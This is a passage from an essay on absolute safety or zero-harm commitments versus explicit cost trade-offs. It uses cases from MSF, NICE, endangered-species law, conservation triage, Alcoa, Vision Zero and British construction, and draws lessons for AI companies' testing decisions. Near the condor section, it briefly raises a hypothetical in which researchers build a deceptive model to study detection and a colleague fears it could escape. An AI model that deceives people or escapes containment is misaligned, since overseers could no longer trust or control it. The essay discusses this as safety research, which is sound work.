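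Cone, MSF's American director, gave the reasons in *There is no such thing as “free” vaccines*. He wrote that donors often restrict where a gift goes and who receives it, which can delay a campaign in an emergency. Free doses also discourage new manufacturers from entering the market, and companies can use them to justify high prices for everyone else. A donor can stop giving at any time. According to Cone, Uganda was short of a meningitis drug that Pfizer had promised to donate. He added that the vaccine donation would not help children in countries such as Jordan and Thailand, where governments could not afford the vaccine.

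These are mostly arguments about consequences, so MSF was not treating its policy as sacred in the strict sense. It had also broken the policy two years earlier, which Cone says "overwhelming pragmatic needs" required. The policy was closer to a fixed limit with a rare exception, and in 2016 MSF seems to have seen a tragic choice between children it could vaccinate immediately and children who might get the vaccine later if prices fell. The refusal was also a bargaining move. Anders (2016), in *Thanks but no thanks*, reported that MSF hoped it would push Pfizer into following GSK. Like the buyer in Schelling's example who cannot pay more, MSF made itself harder to satisfy with anything but a lower price.

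One objection to the refusal is that children could die for the sake of a negotiation. KFF's *MSF’s Refusal Of Pneumonia Vaccine Donation Raises Questions About Pricing* quotes The Atlantic, which wrote that the refusal "could well imperil children who would have received those vaccines". Pfizer said it strongly disagreed with MSF's policy and repeated its offer. At three doses each, a million doses would fully vaccinate about 330,000 children. No one seems to have published a count of the children who went without the vaccine.

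The number was probably much smaller than 330,000, because MSF could already buy GSK's version cheaply for many emergencies. Even after both companies had cut their prices, MSF used only 474,402 doses in about two years under the emergency supply system that WHO and several aid organizations set up in 2017. Still, a free supply might have reached some children sooner, and MSF should have estimated how many. Cone's article doesn't include an estimate, so readers had to judge the refusal without one.

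On November 11, a month after the refusal, Pfizer announced that humanitarian organizations could buy its vaccine for $3.10 a dose. It would also donate the first year's proceeds to groups helping refugees, and give away single-dose vials in the meantime. Pfizer had other reasons to lower its price, so the timing alone doesn't show that the refusal worked. GSK had cut its price two months earlier. MSF had delivered a petition with more than 416,000 names that April (MSF, 2016), and WHO had begun talks on emergency supplies in June. Pfizer also tied the new price to a four-dose vial due in 2017, which it must have started developing before the refusal.

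It is therefore impossible to say how much the refusal contributed. The best evidence that it helped is that MSF had accepted free doses in 2014 and then waited almost two years without getting a lower price from either company. But this compares only two moments, and much else had changed between them. Even the lower price did not fully solve the problem, since *Effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccination campaigns in humanitarian settings* describes use of the vaccine in emergencies as still uncommon.

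### What England pays for a year of healthy life

MSF never said how many missed vaccinations it would accept for a lower price. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, publishes its exchange rate between money and health. In doing so it resists a strong impulse that the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the rule of rescue. NICE's *Our principles* describes this as the desire to help an identifiable person in mortal danger "no matter how much it costs", and explains that NICE cannot follow it because its main concern is the needs of the whole population. Participants who were angry at the hospital director for letting Johnny die felt the same impulse.

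NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state that people consider half as good. To score a state of health, patients answer questions on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A model based on the general public's judgments then converts the answers into a single number, as NICE explains. A score of 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than being dead. NICE then compares a new treatment with the existing one:

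Cost per QALY gained = extra cost / extra QALYs.

Suppose patients with a certain disease now live for two years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 1 QALY. A new drug would give them three years at 0.6, or 1.8 QALYs, and would cost £32,000 more per patient. The NHS would pay £32,000 for an extra 0.8 of a QALY, or £40,000 per QALY. Since April 2026, NICE has used a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (the previous range was £20,000 to £30,000), so it would probably reject the drug at this price. The manufacturer can respond to a draft rejection by lowering the price. If it reduced the extra cost to £24,000 per patient, the drug would cost £30,000 per QALY and have a good chance of approval.

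NICE makes limited exceptions. It accepts prices about 10% higher on average for curative treatments, and it can allow more for diseases that involve serious health inequalities. For ultra-rare diseases it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000, because drugs for very few patients are hard to develop and test. An identifiable patient may benefit from one of these exceptions, but she qualifies because of her disease, not because of press coverage.

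The public seems to want something between a strict price and no price at all. In 2006, NICE asked its Citizens Council, a group of ordinary people from across the UK, whether it should follow the rule of rescue. According to NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of the 27 members said it should in certain exceptional cases, and six opposed any exception. Even the majority accepted that the NHS's resources were limited and proposed conditions, such as a good chance of a longer life and a significant improvement in its quality. They were willing to discuss a limit when asked to design one, which fits Baron and Leshner's finding that people soften absolute values when they think about particular cases. However, 27 people who spent three days on the question may not be typical of a public that reads about a dying child in the news.

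NICE can also lower prices by saying no. *NICE's new methods* gives the example of Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug that NICE rejected in 2016 because its likely benefits did not justify its cost. After a long campaign by patients and their families, the NHS and the manufacturer agreed on a confidential price in 2019. NICE and MSF both sought a better deal by refusing, while patients waited. NICE could do this without treating anything as beyond price, because the manufacturer believed NICE would turn down a drug that cost too much.

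Publishing a price does not protect it from pressure, though. The British government raised NICE's range as part of a trade deal with the United States. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, point to American trade threats and drug companies' warnings that they would invest elsewhere. They also argue that even the old range was too high, because existing research suggests that the NHS can produce a QALY for about £13,000 by spending on its other services. In the example, the £24,000 that bought 0.8 of a QALY through the new drug could have bought about 1.8 elsewhere, so approving the drug would leave patients as a whole about one QALY worse off per person treated.

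Critics of the wider trade deal cite an estimate that if it adds £1 billion a year to the cost of new medicines in England, about 4,500 more people will die each year because the NHS can afford less of other care. The estimate depends heavily on what the NHS would cut. NICE holds that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, and supporters of the deal expect it to bring investment in research. But critics could make the estimate only because NICE had published a number. If NICE had said that every life was beyond price and then quietly approved more expensive drugs, the same pressure would have been much harder to detect.

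### How far this applies to AI companies

Jurors punished General Motors for a memo that put a price on life, but NICE publishes its price and keeps its authority. This is probably partly because of who benefits. The NHS has a limited budget, and money not spent on one patient can help another, so NICE can honestly describe its decisions as tragic trade-offs between patients. An AI company that releases a model early can say the same only insofar as the revenue pays for safety. If it would spend 5% of an extra $1 billion on safety research, then $50 million of the gain goes to safety and $950 million to ordinary business. Outsiders could check such a claim if the company published its budget.

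NICE also does not sell the medicines it judges. An AI company that decided for itself how much a reduction in risk was worth would be more like a drug manufacturer deciding how much the NHS should pay, and other people would bear most of the harm if it chose badly. It could still follow NICE in setting a standard, and describing which kinds of case may be exceptions, before a particular product comes up for a decision. Executives would then have to argue openly for changing the standard instead of finding a reason to treat the latest model as special.

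Doctors and nurses need a license, which they can lose for putting patients in danger, and they owe duties to patients that an employer cannot cancel. Nobody needs a license to train an AI model, and an engineer's formal duties are mostly to the company. Some of what looks like the effect of a hospital's mission may come from these professional rules. If so, an equally sincere mission should have less effect at an AI company. Duggan's results are discouraging because nonprofit hospitals responded to financial incentives even with such rules in place.

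The largest difference between medicine and AI is in what people can count. A hospital that aims for zero harm to patients can see from its infection records how far it has fallen short, and the same kind of record revealed the damage after the private equity takeovers. An AI company can count the faults its tests find or the harmless requests its model refuses, but it has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate how much six more weeks of testing would reduce the danger. Suppose those six weeks would cost $1 billion for the invented company that would pay $5 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. If the tests lower the chance by that much, they are a bargain. If they lower it by one in 100,000, the company is paying at a rate of $100 billion for a one-in-a-thousand reduction, 20 times its limit. Sincere engineers could defend either estimate, and the company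 could not use a published threshold to decide between them.

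## Evidence from conservation: saving every species or choosing among them

Conservation agencies, like hospitals, can count what they protect, but conservationists have still argued for decades about whether to weigh a species against money. Some hold that people must try to save every species, while others want to rank them and spend money where it does the most good. In 1973 the United States passed a law close to the first view, and it soon stood in the way of an expensive project.

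### The fish and the dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. Six years later a zoologist found a three-inch fish in the river that nobody had described before, the snail darter. Four months after that, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required federal agencies to ensure that nothing they authorized, funded or carried out would jeopardize an endangered species. TVA had built 70% to 80% of the dam by the time the government listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975.

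Opponents of the dam sued. The trial judge accepted that the reservoir would probably destroy the fish but refused to stop a project on which TVA had already spent $78 million. An appeals court overruled him in January 1977 and ordered TVA to stop. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld that order six to three, although the dam was nearly ready to operate. In the majority opinion, published by Justia, the Court found that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Earlier laws had required agencies to protect species only as far as was practicable and consistent with their main purposes, and Congress had deliberately left those limits out of the 1973 law.

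The judges ruled for the fish because they held that Congress had already set the priority and that courts had no authority to reopen it, not because they considered the fish sacred themselves. They also relied on a House committee report that called the value of species "incalculable", which can mean either that it is beyond price or that nobody yet knows what it is. The committee seems to have mostly meant the second, since it argued from self-interest that an unstudied plant might contain a cure for cancer. Someone who thinks this way can support a fixed limit as insurance against ignorance. Many people who want AI companies to follow strict safety rules could make the same argument about catastrophes that nobody knows how to estimate.

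TVA told Congress's spending committees that the dam and the fish could both survive. It had moved some snail darters to the nearby Hiwassee River and reported that they were doing well, although the Interior Department thought TVA had not studied the new river carefully enough. The committees kept funding the dam and in 1977 recommended another $2 million for relocating species that threatened to delay TVA projects. The claim that both could survive resembled trade-off denial, because the dam would still destroy the fish's only known natural habitat at the time.

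### How the rule acquired an exit

Congress reacted quickly to the Supreme Court's decision. Dingle's *The Flooding of an American Canaan* reports that the Senate voted 94 to 3 in July 1978 to allow exemptions from the Act, and the House passed a similar bill by 384 to 12 in October. The new law created a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could weigh projects case by case and exempt them.

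In January 1979 the committee considered Tellico and unanimously refused to exempt it. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, compared the dam's benefits with only the cost of finishing it and concluded that "it doesn't pay, which says something about the original design". Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who had helped write the exemption law, responded with a bill to abolish the committee. Later that year Congress used a clause in a large energy spending bill to let TVA finish the dam regardless of any other law. President Carter signed the bill in September, and TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

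The absolute rule therefore protected the river for almost three years, counting from the appeals court's order. The evidence that it caused the delay is unusually good, because TVA had planned to finish in 1977 and the trial judge would have let it. By banning any balancing of the fish against the dam, the rule also gave officials the time, and TVA a reason, to discover that the dam was a poor investment even without counting the fish. In August 1978, two months after losing in the Supreme Court, TVA published a comparison of the costs and benefits of several ways to complete the project, and the committee based its refusal on those figures.

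An AI company that has nearly finished training a model is in a position similar to TVA's. The money it has already spent is gone whether or not it releases the model, but managers may still treat that money as a reason to go ahead. A fixed limit can stop them long enough to compare only the remaining costs and benefits, though whoever has the final say can still reject the result, as Congress did.

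The rule deserves less credit for the fish's survival. TVA had begun moving snail darters before the appeals court stopped the dam, though the new law gave it good reason to do so. The transplanted population lasted, biologists later found others elsewhere, and the government took the fish off its list of protected species in 2022. In 2025, a team including the Yale biologist Thomas Near concluded that the snail darter was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. Even with an absolute rule, someone has to decide what it covers, and that decision can be wrong.

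Tellico was also an extreme case. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, examined 88,290 reviews of federal projects by the Fish and Wildlife Service between 2008 and 2015. In these reviews, the agency never stopped or extensively altered a project by finding that it would jeopardize a species. The count alone cannot show why. Agencies and builders may have dropped their worst plans before asking for a review, in which case the rule protected species by deterring harmful projects. But officials who feared another Tellico may also have avoided findings that would trigger the ban.

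### An exemption in fifteen minutes

The exemption committee normally has to find that a project has no reasonable alternatives, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters to a region or the nation, and that the applicant has acted in good faith. It has granted an exemption this way only twice, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The second exemption covered logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl, and a court later overturned it, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the latest exemption.

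In January 2025, President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter, but it did not meet that year. It met on March 31, 2026, and voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico (Greene, *Time*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran (Brown, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, 2026). The meeting took 15 minutes (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026).

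The committee could act so fast because it used a different part of the law, which says it "shall" grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds that national security requires one. Lawyers disagree about whether the committee must still follow its usual steps. On the government's reading, nobody has to compare the benefits of drilling with the danger to wildlife. Officials used one absolute priority, national security, to override another, the protection of species, and never made the case-by-case judgment that Congress had created the committee to make.

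The species at greatest risk is Rice's whale. The National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In 2025 it found that oil and gas work could threaten their survival unless companies took precautions, such as measures to keep ships from hitting them. The companies had been producing oil under those precautions. Hegseth's concern still had some basis, because a court had thrown out the agency's previous study in 2024, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could halt its operations. The agency finished the new study in time to avoid a gap.

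The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and the agency's study assumed a lease could last 40 years. The war may end long before then. Earthjustice says the committee had never exempted an entire industry before, and that the decision could affect at least 20 endangered and threatened species. But Mike-DefendAnimals (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, points out that the order keeps some existing measures to avoid or reduce harm.

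Lifting the limit also reduced the pressure to study the danger. In April, a judge in Louisiana withdrew his order that the fisheries agency redo its study of the industry's effects on Rice's whale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026). *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June another judge ruled that a challenge to the 2025 study no longer mattered because of the exemption. Three challenges to the exemption itself were dismissed in district court in November. The last of these rulings did not decide whether the exemption was lawful, and related cases continue in a federal appeals court.

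Nobody can yet say how many whales the exemption will kill, if any, because that would require estimating how many would have died under the old precautions. With so few whales, one or two deaths could also be due to chance. The case is better evidence about how to design exemptions. An AI company might allow an exception to its testing rule for emergencies and let one executive declare them. If the exception also ends the duty to test, nobody will later be able to tell what harm it did. The company could instead require testing to continue after the release and set a date for the exception to expire.

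The government has also proposed four rule changes that would affect more ordinary decisions under the Act. According to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), they would give officials more freedom to take economic effects into account, both in choosing which species to protect and in choosing how to protect them. If they take effect, the law will move even further from the Supreme Court's reading of it.

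### Ranking species for rescue

The Act forbade agencies to trade a species for a dam, but it did not give them enough money to save every listed species. Leah Gerber (2016), in *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery*, found that recovery plans for 1,125 American species required $1.21 billion a year and received less than a quarter of it. The money was also spread very unevenly, and some species got more than their plans required and still did badly. Gerber calculated that the surplus spent on these "costly yet futile" plans could have covered the shortfall for more than 180 other species.

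Madeleine Bottrill and colleagues (2008) argued in *Is conservation triage just smart decision making?* that managers should choose deliberately which species to help. In emergency medicine, triage means that doctors with too many patients first treat those they can help most. Bottrill and colleagues proposed that conservationists similarly consider each project's benefit, cost and chance of success. They objected to the idea that triage means giving up on species, because managers with limited budgets already leave some without help. Managers who lack a stated method make these choices less visibly and probably less well.

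Michael Parr and colleagues (2009) replied in *Why we should aim for zero extinction*, fearing that if conservationists announced which losses they would accept, governments would give them less money and people would try less hard. On this view, the budget depends partly on the goal. A minister who hears that experts have given up on 50 species may ask why he should pay to save the next 50. The rain-forest experiment gives this fear some support, since people accepted more destruction once every option involved some destruction.

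Which approach saves more species depends largely on how much extra money the goal of saving every species attracts. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers who rank projects save one species for every $1 million, while managers who refuse to give up on any species take on harder cases and spend $1.5 million for each one they save. With $30 million, the first group saves 30 species and the second saves 20. The second group would need $45 million to save 30, so its refusal to accept losses would have to raise the budget by half. That might happen during a popular campaign and not in an ordinary year.

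Neither side could measure that effect, because nobody has observed the same country under both goals. Gerber's figures are evidence that a nearly absolute law did not produce an adequate budget, but Congress might have given even less under a law that openly accepted extinctions. The figures are better evidence that absolute language can conceal choices, since officials gave some species far less money than their recovery plans required under an Act whose wording gave every listed species a claim to survive.

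Supporters of zero extinction must also decide what to protect first. The Alliance for Zero Extinction, a group of conservation organizations, has concentrated on places that contain the last population of a highly threatened species. *Pinpointing and preventing imminent extinctions* (Ricketts et al., 2005) counted 595 such sites, which held 794 species. Protecting those sites first is a way of setting priorities that puts urgency ahead of cost. Donors may accept it more easily because it does not declare any species expendable.

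### New Zealand's formula

New Zealand's Department of Conservation helped to develop a more explicit method. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, scored each project as

E = W × B × S / C.

B is the benefit, measured as how much the project, if it works, would raise the species' chance of being secure in 50 years. S is the chance that the project will work, and C is its cost. W is a weight for the value of the species. Managers may set it higher for a species with no close relatives, for example, or set it at 1 for every species to treat them all as equally valuable.

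Suppose a rare parrot has a 20% chance of being secure in 50 years without help and an 80% chance if its project succeeds. A snail has a 50% chance without help and a 90% chance with it. The table uses invented figures and gives both species a weight of 1.

| Species | Benefit (B) | Chance of success (S) | Cost (C), in millions | Score (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.6 | 0.5 | $6 | 0.05 |
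| Snail | 0.4 | 0.9 | $1 | 0.36 |

A manager who ranked species by danger would choose the parrot, but the formula ranks the snail first. For the price of the parrot project, a manager could pay for six projects like the snail's, which together would be expected to secure about 2.2 species, compared with 0.3 for the parrot project. The parrot would rank first only if managers valued it more than 7.2 times as much as the snail. Some people might, but they would have to state that figure to use the formula.

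Joseph, Maloney and Possingham applied the method to 32 projects in New Zealand. The same budget could fund 16 of them if every species had equal weight and 11 if managers gave some species extra value. Ranking projects only by threat or species value funded fewer of them than methods that also used cost and the chance of success. These results are calculations that depend on experts' estimates of benefits and success, and a funded project may still fail to save its species.

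Managers use the formula to compare one species with another under a budget somebody else has already set, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a species is worth. This makes the choice tragic instead of taboo. An AI company's safety team could do the same. Even if the company's leaders refuse to discuss how much revenue would justify skipping a test, the team could rank its tests by how much each week of work reduces risk, and drop one that has never found anything in favor of one that might. If staff objected to that ranking too, the taboo would make their safety work worse without protecting it from commercial pressure.

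### A gain that left some people out

The New Zealand formula adds up benefits to species, but a total can hide who loses out. Tim Daw and colleagues (2015) describe such a case, a small fishery near Mombasa, Kenya, in *Evaluating taboo trade-offs in ecosystems services and human well-being*. They combined computer simulations of the fishery with local people's accounts of what affected their well-being. For the fishery as a whole, less fishing seemed good for both conservation and profit, because the fish would recover and those who still fished would earn more.

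However, women who fried and sold small, cheap fish stood to lose some of their supply, which depended on the heavy fishing that managers wanted to reduce. Food production and employment could also fall. Daw and colleagues suggested that weighing profits against the well-being of poor women was a taboo trade-off. Managers had not recognized it as an issue, and they had little reason to look for it because the totals were favorable.

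In workshops, people with a stake in the fishery used a simple interactive model to explore how a change that helped one group affected others, and discussed stories about how the coast might develop. They debated the taboo trade-off rather than refusing to discuss it, and considered what would be acceptable. This is encouraging for companies that fear such conversations. But this was a research exercise, and a manager who had to announce the women's losses the next day might have been less forthcoming.

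Something other than the taboo may have concealed those losses. Adding everyone's profits together would hide them even from an official willing to put a price on anything, and poor traders often have little influence over policy. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the fishery with one where the same calculation hid a loss that nobody found shameful. The case still supports checking for overlooked losers when someone claims that everybody wins. If an AI company reports that releasing a model early benefits users and funds safety research, its board could ask about the people who might become targets of misuse and gain nothing from the model.

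### Condors in cages

The dispute over the California condor divided people who all wanted to save the bird, whereas in the Kenyan fishery, conservation threatened some people's livelihoods. By 1982, only 22 condors were left. Government biologists and their allies wanted to capture some and breed them, partly because a condor will often lay another egg if keepers remove the first. Opponents included the environmentalist David Brower and his organization, Friends of the Earth. Some opponents believed that a caged condor was no longer truly a condor, and that it would be better for the species to die out with dignity in the wild.

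They also had practical objections. In 1980 a chick died while biologists were handling it, and California withdrew permission for the work, which delayed the capture of birds until 1982. Opponents also feared that once the condors were in zoos, nobody would protect the land they needed. The National Audubon Society, which had supported captive breeding, sued in 1986 to keep the last few birds in the wild for much the same reason. It won at first but lost on appeal, and in 1987 biologists caught the last wild condor, bringing all 27 surviving birds into captivity.

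Breeders began releasing condors in 1992. At the end of 2023, the US Fish and Wildlife Service counted 561, with 344 of them in the wild. It is uncertain what would have happened without the captures, but the wild population was shrinking fast, and six of the remaining 15 birds were lost in the winter of 1984–85. If 40% had continued to die each year without being replaced, about one would have been left after five years. That projection assumes every year would have been as bad as that winter, and a few chicks might have slowed the decline. Even so, the wild population would have needed a remarkable recovery to reach anything near its present size.

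Some opponents held the condor's wildness sacred, and their defense of it helped delay a measure that very probably saved the species. The species survived the delay but lost the genes of birds that died before biologists could catch them, and every condor alive today descends from only 14 founders. Opponents who worried about the birds' surroundings had a better case, because condors still die of lead poisoning after eating carcasses that contain fragments of ammunition. California did not require all hunters to use lead-free ammunition until 2019. The wild population still depends on releases from captivity and on veterinary care.

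AI safety researchers can face a similar conflict when they consider training a small model to deceive people so they can study how to detect deception. A colleague might object on principle that nobody who cares about safety should build such a model. She might instead object that the model could escape, or that the study would distract from fixing models already in use. The team could reduce those risks with better containment and a separate budget, but no precaution would satisfy the objection on principle.

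## Evidence from workplace and engineering safety: zero targets and proportionate cost

Workplace safety is the closest comparison with AI companies, because the value at stake is safety itself and many of the employers have to make a profit. Large construction, steel and mining companies have adopted policies with names like Zero Harm, Mission Zero and Target Zero, which treat every injury as unacceptable. British law instead lets an employer leave out a precaution, but only if its cost is far out of proportion to the danger.

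### Why aim for zero

A target above zero, such as no more than two deaths next year, seems to accept that some workers will die. Loughborough University's *‘Even one is too much’* makes the case for zero in British construction, where 51 people died in accidents at work in 2023/24, out of 138 in all industries. Supporters also expect the goal to change how people react to an accident. In *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) define the term as the assumption that all accidents at work are preventable. A manager who shares that assumption has to look for the cause of an accident instead of blaming bad luck.

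Three leaders of Press Ganey, a company that advises hospitals, edited a book that urges every American health system to commit to "zero harm as a sacred core value". Press Ganey's *In defense of zero harm*, by a physician who once found the idea implausible, defends it as an aspiration. The book's editors also call zero harm a "never-ending journey", and Zwetsloot and colleagues describe it as a process, not a target. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why, if that is so, the name includes the word "zero".

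### Alcoa

Paul O'Neill ran the aluminum producer Alcoa from 1987 to 1999 and made zero injuries its first goal. When he told investors this at an early meeting, at least one advised clients to sell their shares. By 2000, the annual rate of injuries that caused a worker to miss at least a day of work had fallen from 1.86 per 100 workers to about 0.2. Over roughly the same period, the company's market value rose from about $3 billion to more than $27 billion.

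O'Neill said he told the finance staff that he would fire anyone who calculated how much money safety was saving, because workers would then think he was pursuing it for the money. But when someone was hurt, he required the head of the business unit to tell him within 24 hours and bring a plan to prevent it from happening again. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after learning that fumes had made workers at a Mexican plant ill and that headquarters had not heard about it. His attention to such details is good evidence for the hopeful reading, and it doesn't fit Hanson's theory that people stop examining the details of what they hold sacred.

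Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Across American private industry, the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by about 40% between 1992 and 2000. Alcoa's fell by almost 90% in 13 years, so the national trend explains only part of it. The rise in market value is much weaker evidence, since most share prices rose sharply in the 1990s and Alcoa bought several competitors. Writers on management also like to tell the story because it ended well, and they would rarely write about a company that aimed for zero injuries and failed to reduce them.

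Alcoa may also have had an easier choice than an AI company. A repair that stopped molten metal from splashing on workers often made the plant run better too, so improving safety frequently helped profits. At an AI company, six more weeks of testing might improve a model but would certainly delay the revenue from it.

### Sweden's roads

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Claes Tingvall, one of its founders, who recounts its origins in *Vision Zero: How It All Started*, wrote in 1997 that human life cannot be exchanged for some gain. He added that planners must always take an opportunity to save a life unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same safety benefit. Planners therefore could not decide that a life cost too much to save, but they could compare the costs of two ways to save it,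 much as New Zealand's conservation managers compare species.

Swedish engineers also replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, accepting more crashes because they happen at lower speeds and kill fewer people. They put cable barriers down the middle of rural roads to prevent head-on collisions, and car makers added seat belt reminders. In a study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, Krafft and colleagues (2006) found that 98.9% wore a belt in cars with reminders, compared with 82.3% in cars without them.

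Deaths on Swedish roads fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, about 4.0% a year, but they had already been falling by about 3.2% a year since 1970, when roughly 1,300 people died. If the earlier trend had continued, about 263 people would have died in 2019. On that comparison, Vision Zero saved about 40 lives that year, or more if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easiest improvements ran out. Britain had no national goal of zero and assigned a monetary value to preventing each road death, yet its road deaths fell by 51% over the same years, compared with 59% in Sweden.

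The Swedish government missed its first milestone of no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, when 471 people died. Austroads' *FAQs and Fact Sheets*, from the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, attributes the gains in Sweden and Norway to adopting the zero goal and implementing it strongly. That is plausible, but barriers and roundabouts would presumably save as many lives in a country that built them for other reasons. The goal could still have mattered by persuading politicians to pay for them.

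### Construction companies with and without zero policies

In *UK construction safety* (2017), Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared accident data from 2011–12 to 2014–15 for 20 of the largest British construction companies by turnover. They used the companies' websites to decide which had a zero policy. The table gives the results, as reported by the accident investigation firm Neucom in *Observations on Zero Harm* (2020). Serious injuries are those the law classes as "major" or "specified", such as amputations.

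| | 9 companies with a zero policy | 11 companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Serious injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and serious injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a worker was marginally more likely to have a serious accident on a site run by a company with a zero policy. Their figures imply that the two groups of companies had turnovers of about £31 billion and £22.5 billion, and a gap of one injury per £1 billion could easily arise by chance on that much work. Because the rates are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two. Turnover is also a crude measure of danger, since fitting out expensive offices may take fewer hours of risky labor per pound than digging tunnels. Some companies may also have adopted a zero policy because their safety record was bad.

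Neucom, which favors zero policies, objects mainly to the use of websites. It believes three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke. The company's board had signed up to "Mission Zero", but courts later found basic failures of safety management there. A director at the company wanted to abandon zero harm and concentrate on serious risks with less bureaucracy, according to Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?* Neucom would therefore move Laing O'Rourke to the group without a zero policy, which would leave three deaths in that group and one among the companies with a zero policy.

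But Neucom reclassified the company after learning about its deaths, and did not check the other 19 in the same way. If fatal accidents mean that a company does not have a real zero policy, no evidence could count against such policies. Companies' websites show which of them made the public promise, though they are a poor guide to what happens on a building site. Outsiders often know little more than that about an AI company. The safety director of another large contractor called his firm's version of zero harm "window dressing for clients", while the firm concentrated on what it saw as the major risks. This supports the view that some companies use a sacred value to look good, although his firm apparently still managed the worst dangers.

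The study therefore gives no good reason to think that zero policies make sites more dangerous. It is evidence against a large benefit, unless companies with zero policies also took on more dangerous work. One possible reason for a small average effect, suggested by Sherratt (2014) in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, is that the target inspires some workers while others dismiss it as unattainable in a dangerous industry.

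### When people stop reporting

Deaths are very hard to conceal, but a zero target gives workers a reason not to report minor injuries such as a sprained wrist, particularly if their team would lose a bonus. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational injury rate underreporting*, checked the injury logs that 38 American construction contractors kept for the government against insurance records. At companies where employees thought that management took safety seriously, 47% of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing, compared with 81% at companies with a poor safety climate.

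If one company of each kind had 100 injuries, the first would log 53, while the second, which cared less about safety, would log 19 and appear almost three times as safe. Probst and colleagues did not compare companies with and without zero targets, so their results do not show that such targets cause under-reporting. A sincere commitment might even improve reporting, as O'Neill's did, if people who report problems get help. *The corporate quest for zero accidents* reports that the policy at Tata Steel's works in the Netherlands was to look for root causes, but several managers insisted on punishing unsafe behavior. Managers there also tended to say that safety and profit reinforced each other, which was not entirely true in practice. This trade-off denial makes it harder for an employee to point out that a deadline is making the work dangerous.

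Even an accurate count of small injuries can be a poor guide to the risk of a large accident. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) warn that a company with almost no recorded injuries may come to feel invulnerable shortly before a large accident. On April 20, 2010, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. Preventing falls on a rig requires different precautions from keeping a well under control. An AI company whose models rarely insult users or give bad medical advice might likewise have learned little from that record about whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

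Eric Thomas, a physician who directs a center for healthcare quality in Houston, argued in 2020 that promising patients zero harm could make them less safe. Some harms are impossible to foresee, such as a bad reaction to a drug the patient has never taken. Others, such as infections from central lines, still occur occasionally when staff follow the best known methods. Thomas thinks an unattainable goal demoralizes doctors and nurses who are already exhausted. Hospitals also depend on them to report harm, and if managers reward them for reaching zero, they may stop reporting it or argue that nobody could have prevented it. He cites the American veterans' health system, which required its facilities to schedule new appointments within 14 days. Many lacked the resources, and employees manipulated the process to appear to meet the goal.

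Thomas would rather have hospitals eliminate the harms they know how to prevent and train staff to notice and reduce other risks. *In Conversation with Eric Thomas about Zero Harm* (Thomas, Mossburg and Lee, 2024) also describes where the two sides agree. Thomas's objections are reasonable, but they rest mostly on examples and on research about goals in general, not on a comparison of patients at hospitals that do and don't promise zero harm. They also apply unevenly to AI, because a hospital can learn to prevent a new kind of harm after it first happens, but an AI company that waits to learn from a catastrophe has already failed to prevent it.

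### As low as reasonably practicable

*Is the 'never event' concept a useful safety management strategy* (Bowie et al., 2021) considers whether health care would do better with a goal that other dangerous industries already use, making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In Britain this is a legal duty. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The board argued that it could not afford to support every roadway, but some were more dangerous than others, and it had not shown that supporting those would cost too much. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that "a computation must be made by the owner", weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

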